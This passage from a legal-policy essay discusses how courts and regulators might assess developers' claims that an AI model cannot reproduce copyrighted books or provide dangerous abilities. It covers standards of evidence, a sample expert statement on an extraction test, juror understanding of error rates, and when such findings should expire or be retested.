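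A judge might decline to order a model's withdrawal on the condition that the developer keeps its filter on and reports every failure to the claimant. Such conditions reduce the harm if the developer's claim turns out to be false, so the judge can reasonably accept weaker evidence for it.

### Three positions on what should count

Under a strict rule, a court or regulator would accept "cannot" only if the model never had the knowledge or the developer has shown that it removed it. No court or scholar seems to have proposed exactly this rule. It is a reconstruction based on the Munich court's view that storing lyrics in a model is itself copying, and on the experiments in which retraining restored what unlearning had apparently erased. The best argument for it is that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model does not have. An expert who proves the knowledge is absent does not have to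 predict future attacks, and the proof still holds if people download the weights.

But even if the knowledge is absent, someone could add it later by retraining the model or letting it search the web. The strict position would also reject many true claims. A developer can document that it left a particular novel out of the training data, but it can hardly show that it left out everything from which a model might learn chemistry. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Addington*. It declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt because psychiatrists might never be able to provide it, and patients who needed treatment would go without. The strict position makes most sense when the dispute is about what the weights store.

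Others would judge a model by realistic use. Sag takes this view of fair use, and Judge Alsup came close to it in *Bartz* when he relied on what reached Claude's users. The EU directive lists "reasonably foreseeable use" among the circumstances that determine whether a product is defective. The argument is that only a model's outputs hurt people, so a rule that ignored use could fault a model for a paragraph that nobody will ever see.

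This works well for lost book sales but badly for weapons, where one competent user may be enough to cause the harm. The company also usually holds the only records of how people use its product. The law doesn't always excuse a company because somebody misused its product. Under the Council of the EU's text, a company remains fully liable for a defective product even if a third party contributed to the damage by exploiting a security vulnerability in it.

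The remaining position weighs tests by the testers' measured effort and error. The EU's code of practice comes closest, since it requires elicitation that matches that of likely misusers and a safety margin based on how accurate similar assessments have been. PCAST similarly wanted a known error rate before courts admitted a forensic method. Neither addressed inability claims in lawsuits, so applying their approach there is again a reconstruction. This position gives developers a reason to test harder, and it allows the same result to be good enough for a damages claim but too weak to support a dangerous release.

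The main objection is that the error rate may be misleading. Planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones, and a figure such as "90 per cent" can make a poor test look scientific. Measuring the error rate also takes money and access that companies have but most authors lack. These are good reasons to treat a measured error rate as a minimum, but they do not help an expert who has measured nothing.

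This last position seems the best general rule, partly because it can use the evidence that the other two rely on. Proof that a developer left the material out makes it less likely, before any test begins, that the model has the ability. Data on real use help determine which methods the test should cover and how many attempts it should include.

### Rewriting "the model cannot reproduce the books"

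An expert who accepts that rule has to put the effort and the error into her testimony. Instead of "the model cannot reproduce the books", she might write:

> From 2 to 13 March 2026 I tested version 2.1 of the model. I had the weights and used no output filter. I chose 1,000 passages at random from each of the thirteen books. For each passage, I prompted the model once with the preceding 50 tokens and once with the preceding 800, for a total of 26,000 prompts. I used beam search and did not retrain the model. No output matched a book for more than 30 words in a row. For each book taken alone, I am 95 per cent confident that this method would extract a longer match from fewer than 0.3 per cent of its passages. The same method found 18 of 20 books that other researchers had already extracted from this model by more intensive methods. It may miss a larger share of books that are harder to extract.

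An opponent can challenge every part of this. She can ask why the expert did not retrain the model, or point out that two misses in 20 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 28 per cent. The bare "cannot" gives her much less to question, and rules on forensic testimony already discourage absolute claims of that kind.

A judge should not word a finding as a percentage. In *S-B*, the trial judge had written that the father was 60 per cent likely to have injured the baby and the mother 40 per cent. The UK Supreme Court considered such percentages "positively unhelpful" when a judge cannot identify who did it. A court that has to answer yes or no can still narrow the question. It could find, for example, that "version 2.1, without a filter, would not give a substantial part of any of these thirteen books to a user who prompts it with text from the book and does not retrain it". Nobody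 could reasonably apply that finding to version 3.

### Whether jurors would understand

Jurors may not follow testimony about beam search and confidence bounds, so the expert can give them a shorter version, such as "I tried to get these 13 books out of the model and never got more than 30 words in a row. When I tried 20 books that I knew it could reproduce, I failed to get two of them."

Research on forensic evidence suggests that jurors can use information about error rates. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 mock jurors written testimony about either a fingerprint comparison or a new technique for comparing voices. Information about error rates reduced guilty votes among at least some participants. The odds of a guilty vote were also about seven times as high for fingerprints as for voices. Jurors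 may bring equally strong beliefs about AI to court, and those could outweigh the expert's caveats.

Changing only the wording seems to achieve less. Springer, a research assistant at an American centre for forensic statistics, reports that the language examiners use to express a match, however strong, has little impact on jurors. The National Institute of Justice even describes an experiment in which a concession by the expert made fingerprint analysis seem *more* credible. An AI expert who admits that she missed two books in 20 might likewise gain more trust than her test justifies.

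Brief instruction may help jurors assess expert testimony. In *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making*, LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023) tested a four-minute video that explains what forensic experts may properly say. Criminal Legal News reports that mock jurors who had not seen the video tended to rate both good and bad testimony highly, while those who had seen it were more likely to mark down the bad testimony. A judge could show jurors a similar video about AI tests, explaining that the less sensitive a test is, the less a model's failure tells them about whether it has the ability.

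All these experiments concerned evidence that two samples match, mostly in criminal cases, so nobody knows how jurors would react to qualified claims about an AI model. But courts already expect jurors to apply ideas that researchers barely understood when the law adopted them. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged it knew of no directly relevant studies of how jurors distinguish the three standards of proof, but it kept all three. Judges will also make many findings about AI without a jury, as in *Kadrey*, and they have time to read the long version.

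### How long a finding should last

In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd had forecast 97 per cent for 2030, and was still more optimistic than most of the other forecasters on the same panel.

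Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares another group's predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. For Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A regulator cannot assume that an error of that size is harmless, because hacking is one of the abilities it most needs to anticipate.

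These figures concern new models. Releasing version 3 does not make version 2.1 better at mathematics, so a finding about a fixed set of weights becomes less reliable only as people invent better ways to use or attack them. A finding about "the company's models" or a product such as ChatGPT also becomes less reliable each time the company changes which models that name covers.

How soon a finding becomes too doubtful to rely on depends on the stakes. If the claim starts with probability $q_0$, and each month there is a chance $h$ that someone finds a way to defeat it, it falls below the threshold $\theta = L/(L+G)$ after

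$$t = \frac{\ln(\theta/q_0)}{\ln(1-h)} \text{ months.}$$

A claim might be 99.5 per cent likely to be true today, with a 1 per cent chance each month that a new method defeats it. The probability that it is still true would stay above the 50 per cent threshold of the copyright example for nearly six years, but would fall below the 99 per cent threshold of the weapons example in about two weeks. The monthly rate here is invented, but a regulator could estimate a real one from how long earlier claims survived.

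An expiry date is the simplest response. It forces the company to provide fresh evidence, but the date will be somewhat arbitrary. The company might replace its model the day after the test, or a sound finding might lapse even though the model's weights haven't changed.

Retesting can instead follow an event, such as a new version, a weaker filter or a published attack. The EU directive has a comparable rule for compensation claims. An injured person normally has ten years to claim from when the product reaches the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period. DataGuidance notes that this includes changes made by a software update or by an AI system's continued learning. Minor updates do not restart the period. An AI regulator could adopt a similar distinction, but it would have to check that updates the company calls minor really are minor. Testers should also add newly published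 methods, because repeating the old test on the same weights will mostly produce the same result.

An undertaking, which is a formal promise to the court, suits a claim that depends on a filter. The developer promises to keep the filter at its tested settings and to tell the other side before changing it. Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers to maintain its guardrails served much the same purpose. An undertaking gives more assurance than a press release because a court can punish a breach, but it doesn't help with model weights that other people have already downloaded.

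Reopening a judgment should remain the last resort. Under Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that loses in an American federal court has at most a year to ask the court to reopen the case because of new evidence, and must show that it could not have found the evidence in time with reasonable diligence. An author who loses might meet that test if researchers invent a better extraction method six months later, but after two years she would normally be too late. Injunctions are more flexible, because a court can change one when continuing to enforce it is no longer fair. In child protection cases, the UK Supreme Court expects judges to be prepared to revise a finding in light of later evidence, since a mistake could leave a child in danger.

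Damages for past copying rarely justify the same flexibility, because both sides need to know when the case is over. For an author who loses such a case, the wording of the judgment matters more than the chance of reopening it. If the court found that "the model" cannot reproduce her book and she later sues over the next version, the developer may argue that she has already lost on that question. She has a much better answer if the finding names version 2.1 and the expert's methods.
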